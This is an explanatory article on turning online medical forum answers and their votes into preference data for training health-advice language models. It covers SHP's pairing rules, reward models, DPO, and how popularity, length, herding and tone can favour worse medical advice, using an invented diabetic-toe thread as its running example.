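# Online medical question forums as preference data for training language models to give health advice

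## Medical question forums and preference training

Medical question forums are websites where people describe a health problem and strangers, some of them doctors, reply in public. On many forums, readers vote on the replies. Researchers collect these exchanges to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give health advice. A doctor's reply can serve as an example for the model to copy, and votes can show which of two replies people preferred. However, people sometimes prefer the reply that gives worse medical advice.

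In an invented thread on r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, a 61-year-old man on insulin writes that he stubbed his toe two days ago. The toe is now red, he thinks there is a splinter in it, and he asks how best to remove it. A doctor whose credentials the moderators have checked replies: "Leave it alone. Red toe plus diabetes means someone looks at it today. Urgent care or ER." Another user, with no medical training, writes four friendly paragraphs. She says she is sorry he is hurting and that her father had the same thing, advises him to soak the foot in salt water and wipe the tweezers with alcohol, and asks him to let everyone know how it goes. By evening the doctor's reply has a score of 12 (upvotes minus downvotes, plus the one point Reddit adds) and hers has 47.

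The example is medically realistic. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) discuss an almost identical question from a 67-year-old woman on insulin, who their physicians thought needed to go to the emergency department. The researchers fault any reply that explains how to remove the splinter, even if it also recommends emergency care.

Turning the invented thread into preference data requires choosing which answer to mark as preferred. With the same two answers, labeling by votes would train a model to prefer the one recommending tweezers, while labeling by credentials would train it to prefer the one recommending urgent care.

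### What each kind of site leaves behind

r/AskDocs is the largest open source of this kind in the research discussed here. It had more than 550,000 subscribers by January 2024, according to Snell, Westhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset*, who gathered about 1.0 million posts and 2.1 million comments from July 2013 to October 2022. Anyone may answer. Moderators exclude pseudoscience, payment for answers and AI-generated text, but otherwise a lay reply stands next to a doctor's. In a somewhat smaller collection, Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *MedRedQA for Medical Consumer Question Answering*, found that only a third of posts had drawn any comment, and that verified medical professionals wrote 20% of the responses. The professionals were barely terser than everyone else, at 51 tokens (words or pieces of words) per comment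 against 54, so the invented thread exaggerates the usual gap in length.

A label beside the username marks a verified clinician. *MedScore* (2025), a project on checking the facts in medical answers, used a list of 113 such labels, some of which name a specialty. The label's reliability depends on how well moderators check credentials. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used replies tagged "Physician" but did not verify the credentials themselves and had no information on the doctors' experience.

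Every r/AskDocs reply has a score, and some also show the writer's credential. Dataset builders disagree about how much to trust the scores. Nguyen and colleagues considered only comments from verified physicians and took the highest-scoring one, provided its score was above the default of 1. *MedScore* ignored scores on the grounds that they favor popular content over informative content. Occasionally a thread also includes the patient's reaction. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) started from about 1.8 million posts and ended with 2,437 conversations in which the patient asked the physician follow-up questions.

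On Medical Sciences Stack Exchange, part of a network of question sites that began with programming, readers also vote answers up and down, but the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Meta Stack Exchange, the network's own discussion site, describes the accepted answer as the one that solved the asker's problem or answered it most thoroughly. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker, and many askers never return to choose an answer or to change their choice when a better one arrives. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that askers across the network's technical and non-technical sites accepted an answer 59% of the time, counting only questions with at least two answers.

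*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats acceptances and vote scores as separate signals in its data from Stack Overflow, the programming site, because an acceptance reflects one person's judgment and a score combines many people's. Both signals mechanically favor whichever answer came first. Votes are also subject to herding, in which a visible high score attracts more upvotes.

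A more basic limitation for health advice is that Medical Sciences Stack Exchange closes requests for diagnosis, treatment recommendations or second opinions, so the man with the red toe would get no answer there. The site welcomes questions about pharmacology or clinical guidelines, and some of its answers cite research. *Generating Biomedical Question Answering Corpora from Q&A forums* (2020) found 1,383 questions there with answers citing papers in PubMed, the index of biomedical research. Those answers averaged about four votes each, which is little evidence for ranking them.

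On consultation sites such as iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, a doctor rather than a crowd answers each patient's question. *MedDialog* (2020) collected 257,454 English consultations from the two sites, with an average of exactly one message from each side per consultation. Two smaller collections that researchers often reuse have the same format; *BRIDGE* (2025) counts 111,996 records in the HealthCareMagic set and 7,231 in the iCliniq set. Because there is no second answer to compare with the first, the data show only that a doctor wrote a particular reply to a particular question.

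Forum datasets can contain less variety than their record counts suggest. Cohen, Elhadad and Birk (2013), in *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services*, studied four sites where physicians answered the public. On WebMD, a large American health portal, three doctors wrote 51% of the physician answers in 2010. On the Israeli site BeOK, doctors' average answer length ranged from 10 to 132 words. A model trained on a site's answers may therefore learn largely the habits of a few doctors.

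### Learning from one answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a question and a single answer. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. SFT goes through the doctor's reply word by word, adjusting the model to make each word more probable given the patient's question and the earlier words of the reply. The penalty for a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is zero for a probability of 100% and about 2.3 for 10%.

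Consultation sites suit supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on about 100,000 HealthCareMagic conversations and kept about 10,000 from iCliniq for testing. In one iCliniq conversation, a patient with a cold and a one-sided headache fears a brain tumor. The doctor reasonably suggests sinusitis but adds that a tumor headache "will be on both sides," a tendency with many exceptions that a frightened patient should not rely on. The *ChatDoctor* test used replies like this one as the standard for correct answers. SFT cannot mark one sentence of an example as better than another, and it never uses a bad answer for contrast.

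### Learning from two answers

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of one question and two answers, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Such pairs can be collected easily from forums where questions get several replies. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset draws them from Reddit by comparing the replies' scores.

The older route from pairs to a trained model goes through a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs that number. No one tells it what the numbers should be. They emerge from the pairs by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

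$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If the reward model gives the tweezers reply 2.0 and the doctor's reply 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.223), or about an 82% chance that people prefer the tweezers reply. If the data marks the tweezers reply as chosen, the penalty is small (−log 0.82, about 0.2). If it marks the doctor's reply as chosen, the penalty is 1.7, and training brings the two rewards closer together until the doctor's reply eventually has the higher one.

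The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a reward model trained this way can rank two dangerous answers without its scores showing that both are dangerous. The model also learns whatever features happened to distinguish chosen from rejected answers in its training data. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) trained a reward model on Stack Exchange upvotes alone, and that model scored machine-written answers backed by relevant evidence below irrelevant answers taken from related questions.

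Once the reward model exists, it is used to train the language model through reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the language model from producing text that the reward model can't score reliably.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result about the reinforcement learning problem just described: for any reward, one can write down the language model that solves it. They then ran the result backward. If a reward determines the best model, a model implies a reward, namely

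$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the question $x$. Bradley–Terry subtracts one answer's reward from another's on the same question, so the term cancels. What is left is a penalty, or loss, that one can compute from the language model's own probabilities. Write $g(y)$ for how much more likely training has made an answer $y$, on a logarithmic scale:

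$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss compares this gain for the two answers in a pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (*w* for win, *l* for lose).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
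- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near that copy; a larger value holds it nearer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the same curve as in Bradley–Terry.
- $\mathbb{E}$ with its subscript means the average over all pairs in the dataset $D$.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. Both could appeal to a small medical research group.

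Forum data doesn't quite fit standard preference training, in which the model writes both answers and people compare them. Forum users wrote both answers, perhaps in a style the model would rarely produce. When no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the chosen answers, which reduces this mismatch. The model may then learn from a forum's preferred replies twice, first by imitating them and then by comparing them with the rejected ones.

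The DPO formula does not depend on who supplied the preference label. If votes determine the preferred answer in the toe thread, DPO will make the model more likely to recommend the soak and the tweezers, and less likely to recommend having someone look at the toe that day.

### The parts of good health advice

Whether that matters depends on what "better" means for a medical answer, since an answer can be better in some ways and worse in others. Cornelisse and colleagues had clinicians rate answers in ten domains. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a test built from online medical cases, uses five dimensions and sorts cases by the kind of challenge they pose. The two schemes overlap heavily, and combined with Sambara and colleagues' work on mistaken questions, they form seven parts. The right-hand column gives a judgment about what a voter can see on the page.

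| Part | What a good answer does | Can a reader without medical training judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches current medical consensus | Rarely |
| Avoiding harm | Recommends nothing dangerous for this patient and warns of serious risks | Only when the danger is obvious |
| Right urgency | Sends the patient to care as fast as the case requires, and no faster | Rarely |
| Completeness | Covers the question, the next steps and the warning signs | In part: an ignored question shows, a missing warning sign does not |
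| Asking for missing facts | Requests the detail that would change the advice | In part: the asking shows, its relevance may not |
| Correcting false assumptions | Says when the question rests on a mistake | Rarely, since the reader may share the mistake |
| Clear and kind wording | Uses plain, respectful language that fits the reader | Yes |

A model can misjudge urgency by missing an emergency or by causing needless alarm. Yan and colleagues' definition covers both, so a model that sends everyone to the hospital also fails. Emergency referral is the main theme in only 3.3% of their cases, and seeking missing context in 4.5%. If forum votes reflect a similar mix, a model trained on them could learn a great deal about tone but very little about judging urgency.

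Judging how well a response asks for missing facts is harder than it looks. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, point out that physicians ask questions to confirm or rule out particular diagnoses, and prefer "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" to "Has anyone in your family been sick?" A lay reader can tell that the first question is more specific, but it takes medical training to know whether breast cancer was the right thing to ask about.

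Questions that rest on false assumptions are the hardest case for using votes as preference data, and an even harder one for using accepted answers. Sambara and colleagues searched 33,090 r/AskDocs exchanges for replies in which the clinician answered a better question instead of the one asked, and kept 1,103. In one of their illustrations, someone finds a small bump under an armpit and asks for the best lymphoma treatments. The useful reply is that lymphoma is rare and the bump is probably something milder. The person asking, who also chooses the accepted answer, is the least equipped to see that this reply is better than a list of treatments, which would seem to answer the question.

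The length of an answer can make its completeness harder to judge. Cohen and colleagues found that most short WebMD answers gave advice specific to one patient, while most long ones gave general information about the condition. A short answer can contain everything the patient needs and still seem incomplete to someone else voting on it.

Lay readers can judge the wording of a reply well, since they know whether they understood it and whether it felt kind. But wording also seems to influence how they judge the rest of the reply. Chen and Zhang, in *What is the Landscape of Health-Related Information on Q&A Platforms?*, summarize research in which users rated health professionals' answers as more reliable, yet many were drawn to compassionate answers even when these were less accurate. How kind a reply seems also depends partly on who readers think wrote it. *What is Artificial Intelligence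 (AI) "Empathy"?* reports that online participants saw more empathy in replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of the actual author.

Clinicians also disagree in their judgments. When Cornelisse and colleagues had clinicians rate the same outputs across four kinds of health task, two raters picked the same option between 31% and 53% of the time, depending on the task. Their ratings leaned the same way, positive or negative, between 59% and 80% of the time.

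## How forum answers are turned into preference pairs

Answers in forum threads aren't labeled as chosen or rejected, so researchers need a rule for labeling them. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published one in 2023 with the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), including r/AskDocs.

SHP pairs only top-level comments, meaning direct answers to the post, and compares their scores and posting times. An earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so its head start might explain a higher score. SHP therefore keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, and it counts that comment as preferred.

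Here is the toe thread again, with invented times and a third reply:

| Reply | Posted | Score by evening |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor: leave it alone, have someone look at it today | 9:05 a.m. | 12 |
| Friendly user: soak the foot, then use tweezers | 11:30 a.m. | 47 |
| Nurse: the doctor is right, don't soak it, go today | 2:00 p.m. | 20 |

The friendly reply came after the doctor's and outscored it, so SHP would keep that pair, with the tweezers advice as the chosen answer. It would discard the pair made up of the friendly reply and the nurse's, because the friendly reply was posted two and a half hours earlier. It would keep the nurse's reply as preferred to the doctor's. The doctor's advice would appear in the data twice, both times as the rejected answer, even though the nurse agreed with it.

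SHP prefers one answer over another only if it was posted later and scored higher, so the first answer in a thread can never be the chosen one, barring a tie in posting time. If a doctor posts a correct first reply within minutes and it finishes with the top score, it doesn't appear in SHP. That may matter more on a medical forum than on a baking forum, since some medical questions need a fast answer. People who answer late can also read the earlier replies and improve on them. The time rule does nothing about the herding effect, which SHP's creators acknowledge.

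The dataset's card, Stanford's documentation page for it, states the rule backward. Its first condition for preferring comment A to comment B is that A was written "no later than B" and has the higher score, but the card's own explanation rules out those pairs. The card also defines a field for how many seconds after the rejected comment the chosen one appeared, and that number is never negative. In a sample record from Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, an answer with a score of 5 is preferred to one with a score of 2 that appeared 23,048 seconds (about 6.4 hours) earlier. The mistake therefore seems to be in the wording, not the data. Applied to the toe thread, the rule as worded would keep only one pair, in which the tweezers comment is preferred to the nurse's.

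### What survives from r/AskDocs

r/AskDocs supplies 7,219 of SHP's pairs, or 1.9%: 6,449 for training, 315 for validation (checking a model during development) and 455 for the final test. The baking forum alone supplies 47,647. Engineering, cooking and baking together make up 42% of the dataset, and SHP's creators warn that a model trained on one subreddit predicts preferences poorly on an unrelated one.

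A larger successor, SHP-2, has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Its rewritten dataset card no longer includes the table of counts per subreddit, so there is no published figure for r/AskDocs, but file sizes allow a rough estimate. The r/AskDocs files take up 49.9 megabytes in Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, compared with 23.5 megabytes in Stanford NLP's *SHP*. If the average pair took the same space in both, SHP-2 would have about 15,000 r/AskDocs pairs. The true number is probably lower, because the newer format has extra fields. SHP-2 has no pairs from Medical Sciences Stack Exchange, which is not among the 59 sites. The closest match is the biology site.

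Several of SHP's filters work less well for medical questions, though they seem sensible for a general dataset. Its creators started from each subreddit's 1,000 top-scoring posts, searched for similar ones, and kept only posts with a score of at least 10. Popular posts are an unrepresentative sample of medical questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that people on r/AskDocs mostly ask about acute illnesses, while the posts with the most comments were often emotionally charged, including some about suicide, or were general threads such as collections of COVID questions.

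Each comment also needs a score of at least 2, so SHP never includes an answer that readers voted down, or one that nobody voted on, as a rejected example. Every rejected answer is one that readers liked somewhat, but less than the other answer in the pair. A model can learn from these pairs which of two tolerable replies is more popular, but it doesn't see the advice that readers recognized as bad. SHP-2 relaxes this rule for Stack Exchange, where it keeps answers with negative scores on the theory that voters there downvote inaccurate answers. Those votes would be a useful signal for medicine, but SHP-2 includes no medical Stack Exchange site.

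SHP includes only top-level comments, which removes another kind of correction. If a doctor replies to the friendly user's comment to say that soaking is a bad idea, SHP omits the reply and keeps the comment. It also omits edited posts, which on a medical forum could include those where the patient later added a test result. It leaves out posts that Reddit marks as unsuitable for minors too, which probably excludes some questions about sexual health.

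SHP stores each comment's ID, text, time and score, but not whether its author is a verified clinician, so a doctor's reply looks like any other. A researcher could in principle use the ID to find the comment on Reddit and recover the credential, if the comment still exists.

Shortening the patient's post after the data is downloaded may be the most damaging step for medical use. SHP's creators advise keeping the whole input under 512 tokens, because training did not converge on longer inputs. They recommend cutting the post as far as necessary and leaving the two comments whole. Many r/AskDocs pairs would need cutting, since the subreddit's SHP files average about 3,300 bytes per pair. That is roughly 700 tokens, after allowing for field names and assuming about four characters per token.

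The forum's rules ask patients for their age, sex, medications and existing conditions, and posts that follow the rules tend to be longer. Suppose a man with a red toe mentions insulin in his last paragraph, and shortening the post removes it. The remaining text describes an apparently healthy man with a splinter, for whom soaking and tweezers would be reasonable advice, while the doctor's reply refers to diabetes that the post no longer mentions. With the post shortened, the answer that was originally worse may become the better one.

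### Predicting the votes

Stanford NLP trained *SteamSHP-XL*, a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on these pairs. It takes a post and two replies and outputs the letter of the reply it predicts people will find more helpful. It can also serve as a reward model for a single reply. The user puts that reply first and a period second, then uses the probability the model assigns to the first as the reward. The model rates almost any reply above a period, so these rewards usually fall between 0.8 and 1.0, and a reward of 0.9 does not indicate that advice is safe.

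The developers trained it on 125,000 of 392,000 available examples, drawn from SHP and from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. From SHP they used only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. They found that training on fewer pairs with a stronger signal worked better than training on all of them. In the toe thread, this filter would remove the pair in which the nurse's answer beat the doctor's (20 to 12) and keep the one in which the tweezers answer won (47 to 12). A wide margin suggests that voters agreed, but if many of them share a medical misconception, the filter will favor pairs in which the winning answer repeats it.

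On r/AskDocs test pairs, SteamSHP-XL picked the higher-scoring answer 72.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Its average across all sources was 72.8%, and individual subreddits ranged from 67.4% for baking to 80.7% for legal advice. With at most 455 medical pairs in the test, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.721 \times 0.279}{455}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 76%. Even that is somewhat optimistic. The developers tested only pairs that they could trim to 500 tokens, about 90% of the total across all sources, so the number of medical pairs was probably below 455. Several pairs can also come from one thread and share a comment, so they aren't independent. A smaller version with 780 million parameters got 69.2% on r/AskDocs, according to *SteamSHP flan t5 large*. The gap amounts to about 13 pairs, which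 is weak evidence that the larger model handles medical posts better.

These figures measure how often a model predicts the outcome of a vote, under SHP's rule for which votes count, not whether the advice is medically correct. In the toe thread, SteamSHP-XL would be marked right for picking the tweezers, and a model with a good doctor's judgment would be marked wrong. Stanford NLP acknowledge that the replies people found more helpful aren't guaranteed to be more factual, and advise against using the model for ethical judgments or detecting toxicity. An accuracy of 72% could still be useful to someone studying what readers like, but a higher accuracy would not obviously be better for someone who wants safe advice.

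### Other ways to use the same votes

Before SHP, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used a simpler method to build preference pairs from Reddit, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They took two chains of comments under a post that differed only in the last comment, and marked the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They did not correct for when comments were posted. In the toe thread, this method could also produce the pair that SHP discards, with the tweezers answer preferred to the nurse's. But a chain can include replies to replies, so a doctor's correction underneath a bad answer could enter the data. The researchers drew 1.1 million training pairs from subreddits they considered high quality, including r/askscience, r/Fitness and r/SkincareAddiction, but not r/AskDocs.

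For Stack Exchange they used a formula. An answer with $u$ upvotes gets

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with negative votes get −1. The researchers then paired two answers to the same question with different values of $s$, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

Because the score is logarithmic, each extra point requires about twice as many votes as the last, so one person's acceptance counts roughly as much as doubling the crowd's votes. If the replies in the toe thread were Stack Exchange answers with 12, 47 and 20 upvotes, they would score 4, 6 and 4. The doctor's and nurse's answers would tie, so they would not be paired with each other, and the tweezers answer would be preferred to both. Even if the man accepted the nurse's answer, its score would rise only to 5, still below the tweezers answer.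 The formula filters out small leads, much as the SteamSHP developers did with their twofold margin, but it doesn't distinguish popular answers from correct ones. Unlike SHP, it lets unpopular answers appear as rejected examples.

Askell and colleagues used the vote-ranked pairs for a first round of training preference models, followed by a second round on smaller datasets for particular tasks. The first round helped more when they split each ranked pair into two judgments, one that the better answer is good and one that the worse answer is bad. Compared with training on the rankings directly, this raised accuracy after the second round by about 5 percentage points when that round had 500 pairs, and by about 2 points when it had 5,000. They explain that a model trained on the rankings may have to unlearn them when the next task ranks things differently. They also suspected that training on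 preferences alone teaches shallow features such as length. For health advice, this suggests training on votes first and clinicians' judgments afterward, though none of their tests involved medicine.

MedRedQA uses votes only to choose among comments by verified clinicians, keeping the top-scoring one for each question. Nguyen and colleagues began with 600,000 posts and 1.7 million comments from July 2013 to April 2022. They removed material from bots, banned users and deleted accounts, as well as posts with images, which probably excluded many questions about rashes. The final dataset has 51,000 questions, each with one answer.

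Votes can therefore rank one clinician's answer above another's, but they can't rank a lay user's answer above a clinician's. The friendly reply in the toe thread is excluded however many votes it gets. The nurse's answer might well rank above the doctor's, since the forum's labels cover 71 medical occupations and the paper notes that not all of its experts are doctors. The dataset's catalog record (Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues, 2024, *MedRedQA*) lists occupation as a field, so researchers can select only physicians. The team had no one review the answers for quality and relied on credentials and votes to keep out poor ones.

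MedRedQA has no second answer to compare, so it suits SFT and not DPO. Lay replies from the forum would make poor rejected answers, because clinicians and lay users on r/AskDocs most often give the same advice, which is to see a doctor. Pairing two such replies would teach the model to prefer one wording of the same recommendation. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and it relied heavily on grammatical person, with the first person suggesting a layperson and the second or third person suggesting an expert. A reward model trained on clinician-versus-lay pairs could use the same shortcut and give high rewards to replies that merely sound like a doctor's.

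### Permission and AI-written answers

SHP's creators collected the data under Reddit's terms for programmers, without contacting the company. They note on Stanford's dataset card, last updated in March 2023, that under those terms users own what they write and Reddit grants a revocable license to "copy and display" it. The card doesn't mention permission to train models. By July 2023, Reddit's terms expressly withheld that permission unless the content's owners agreed.

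Nguyen and colleagues did more than the terms then required. They got approval from their institutions' ethics committees and from r/AskDocs itself, and paraphrased the examples in their paper so that nobody could search for the patients. They also planned to share a script that downloads the posts, so that users could opt out by deleting theirs. But the catalog record lists CSV and JSON files, and a saved file keeps a post after its author deletes it.

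Google, OpenAI and other companies now pay Reddit to train on its users' posts, and Reddit says the agreements let it enforce users' right to delete their content (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which had no such agreement, for allegedly scraping posts to train its Claude models. Anthropic disputes the claims and argued that the case was really about copyright and belonged in federal court. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent it back to a California state court. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, the ruling settles only where the case is heard. But it matters for anyone training on forum data, because fair use, the defense that helped AI companies in cases about books, applies to copyright claims and not to claims of breaking a website's user agreement.

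A second suit, from October 2025, concerns posts that the scraping company SerpApi allegedly took from Google's search results for Perplexity, an AI search company. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) argues that such cases put a price on access to public information. A judge has let most of the suit go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

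Both suits target companies, and neither settles the legal position of a university group that downloaded posts years ago under older terms. The risk seems greater for a company that wants to build a health chatbot on SHP. The dataset is free to download, but its creators accept no responsibility for what others do with it, and they never had an agreement with Reddit that they could pass on to users. A newer r/AskDocs dataset would be harder to justify on the same basis.

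It would also be harder to keep free of AI-written answers. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, few people had a convenient way to generate a plausible medical reply, so MedRedQA, which stops in April 2022, should contain very few. SHP includes only posts from before 2023. Posts from December 2022 could have received chatbot answers, but those answers would be a tiny part of a dataset that goes back years.

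In later threads, a preference pair might compare a doctor's two hurried sentences with a chatbot's polished paragraphs, and a model trained on the votes would learn to write like another model. Moderators can enforce the r/AskDocs ban on AI-generated text only when they recognize such text. A verified label doesn't rule it out, because the label shows only that the account belongs to a clinician.

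One drawback of older data is that medical advice goes out of date. SHP records when each comment appeared, but the fields listed for MedRedQA don't include a date, so someone training on it can't easily tell an answer written in 2013 from one written in 2022.

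## What votes on medical answers measure

Accuracy probably earns a medical answer upvotes, but an answer also scores higher when it has been on the page longer, appears near the top, already has a high score, fills more of the screen, sounds kind, or comes from someone with a doctor's label. The score also depends on who reads the thread and votes. Researchers still often assume that the top-scoring answer in a thread is the best one. For example, *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025), which tested language models on MedRedQA, describes the dataset's high-scoring answers as "reflecting a consensus on the relevance and quality of the answers."

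### Who votes and what they know

Reddit doesn't reveal who voted on a comment, so the best available guide to who votes is who comments. *AskDoc* (2025) collected r/AskDocs threads from January 2020 to May 2022, with 426,854 comments by 85,423 people. Only 1,641 (1.9%) were physicians, but they wrote 29.8% of the comments, about 77 each compared with three or four for everyone else. If voters resemble commenters, about one in 50 is a physician. If physicians' share of votes matches their share of comments, they might cast nearly a third of the votes. Both figures only approximate the share that comes from people who can judge an answer, since a pharmacist can judge many answers and a dermatologist may be little help with a heart problem.

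Anyone with a Reddit account can vote, whereas Medical Sciences Stack Exchange lets only established users vote on answers, according to *Generating Biomedical Question Answering Corpora from Q&A forums*. Reddit's users also aren't typical patients. Stanford's dataset card for SHP notes that they are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

Some questions attract far more voters than others. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* that the average post on r/medical_advice, a similar subreddit, had a score of only 2 and about three comments. Posts marked as urgent or as involving the worst level of pain drew more of both, and posts with videos drew the most. These scores are for questions, but answers in a quiet thread are unlikely to get many votes either.

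Voters also almost never find out what happened to the patient, whereas someone who follows a forum recipe can report that the cake collapsed. In the toe thread, people vote by evening, and the tweezers answer keeps its 47 points even if a surgeon finds an infected bone three weeks later. Even the patient may not know whether the advice was good, since many minor problems get better after bad advice and some serious ones get worse after good advice. Ameri, Keeling and Salehnejad (2020), in *You Get What You Pay for*, therefore call health advice a credence good, economists' term for something whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using it.

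### How a worse answer can win

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 people choose between answer A, which is accurate, and answer B, which is less accurate but more pleasing. Twenty of them can judge accuracy, and they all choose A. Each of the other 80 chooses B with probability $p$. On average B gets $80p$ votes, and it wins if that is more than half of the total:

$$80p > 50 \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.625$$

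So B wins if more than five in eight of the lay voters prefer it. If a share $e$ of voters can judge accuracy, the break-even point is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{2(1-e)}$$

| Share of voters who can judge accuracy | Share of the other voters B needs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 51% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 100%, and then only for a tie |

The first and third rows roughly match the two guesses about physicians on r/AskDocs. In the first row, almost any preference among lay voters for the pleasing answer decides the vote. The model simplifies scoring, since real Reddit users can upvote both answers or neither, but the basic problem would remain.

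Once $p$ is past the break-even point, adding voters makes the wrong answer, B, more likely to win. At $p = 0.65$, B gets 52% of the votes on average. With 100 voters, B wins about 64% of the time, A wins about 28%, and the rest are ties. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions, chance matters less, and B wins about 93% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model converts a 52–48 split into a difference in reward:

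$$r_B - r_A = \ln\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.08$$

That gap is so small that a reward model trained on every individual vote would rate the two answers almost equally, with B slightly ahead. But preference datasets usually record only which answer won, which turns a nearly even split into a strong preference. Across many threads like this one, each with 100 voters, B would win about 70% of the pairs after dropping ties. The reward gap that fits those labels is about 0.8, ten times as large. With 1,000 voters per thread, it would be about 2.7. SHP includes both scores, so a developer could give close results less weight. The SteamSHP developers dropped close results altogether.

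Even a small reward gap can change what a language model writes. In the equation behind DPO, the optimal model's odds of writing B over A are its odds before training multiplied by $\exp((r_B - r_A)/\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 0.08 multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and a gap of 0.8 multiplies them by about 3,000. Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum but pushes the model in the same direction.

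If the answers with the most votes in many threads have a warm tone, a personal story and a reassuring home remedy, the reward model will also give higher scores to answers with those features on new questions, including ones where reassurance is dangerous.

### Early votes, position and length

The model above assumes that people vote independently, but on most forums they can see earlier votes, which may sway their own. This herding effect is hard to measure from ordinary data, because a comment with a high score may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this problem with an experiment on a news site where users vote on comments. They gave randomly chosen comments a false upvote or a false downvote, then compared them with comments they had left alone. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How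 online ratings affect your judgment*, which likens the site to Reddit.

A false upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. A false downvote had no matching negative effect, because other users tended to correct it. The researchers attribute the upvote's effect to a mix of changed opinions, more people voting and a general tendency on the site to vote up. The final score therefore depends partly on which votes happened to come first (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

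If two equally good medical answers would each end up with 20 points, but the later one gets a stray upvote in its first minutes and finishes with 25, SHP would record the later one as preferred, despite its timestamp rule. The SteamSHP developers' twofold margin would exclude this pair, but the 25% effect is an average, and some comments may have gained far more. Herding also varied by topic in the experiment, so it could be stronger or weaker on a medical forum.

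Position and length seem to matter as well. *The Myopia of Crowds* analyzed 23 million votes across 250 Stack Exchange communities, using a statistical model to predict which available answer would get each vote. The model used features of each answer just before the vote, including its place on the page, its score, its author's reputation and its share of all the words in the thread. Place on the page and share of words were the strongest predictors, and both became more important as the number of answers grew. The author's reputation, the readability of the text and the number of links mattered little.

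Answers seemed to get more votes when they were long compared with the other answers, as four paragraphs would be next to a doctor's two lines. Total word count had a slightly negative association with votes. An answer's age mattered little for any particular vote once the model accounted for the other factors, although older answers still collect more votes in total.

The researchers found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker accepted it than before, so acceptance and votes are not independent evidence. When Askell and colleagues added a point for acceptance to a score based on upvotes, they may have partly counted the asker's opinion twice. Even so, acceptance and score were only weakly correlated, at 0.1 to 0.2. Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did, and the researchers suggest that votes may be the better guide to quality.

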